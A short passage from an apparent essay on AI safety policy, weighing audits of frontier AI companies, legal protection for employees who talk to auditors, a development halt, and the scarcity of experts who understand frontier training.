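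Shlegeris's ten employees may also find it hard to work with auditors, because they depend on their managers' goodwill and could lose it by sharing the information auditors want. Formal permission to talk to auditors would help, but a careless company has little reason to grant it, so a law might have to grant it instead.

A halt could conflict with alignment research that needs the newest models, though researchers would still have plenty to study in existing ones. Supporters of a halt also disagree with Shlegeris about where to direct political effort. Those who think a ban is achievable may see safeguards for a careless company as help for a project that shouldn't exist. Campaigning for a ban will seem a waste of the time left to prepare if you think it can't be achieved.

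All the proposals except a complete halt also need the same few experts. Someone who understands how developers train frontier models could join an audit firm, a regulator or a careless company's safety team, but not all three, and the company will usually pay the most.
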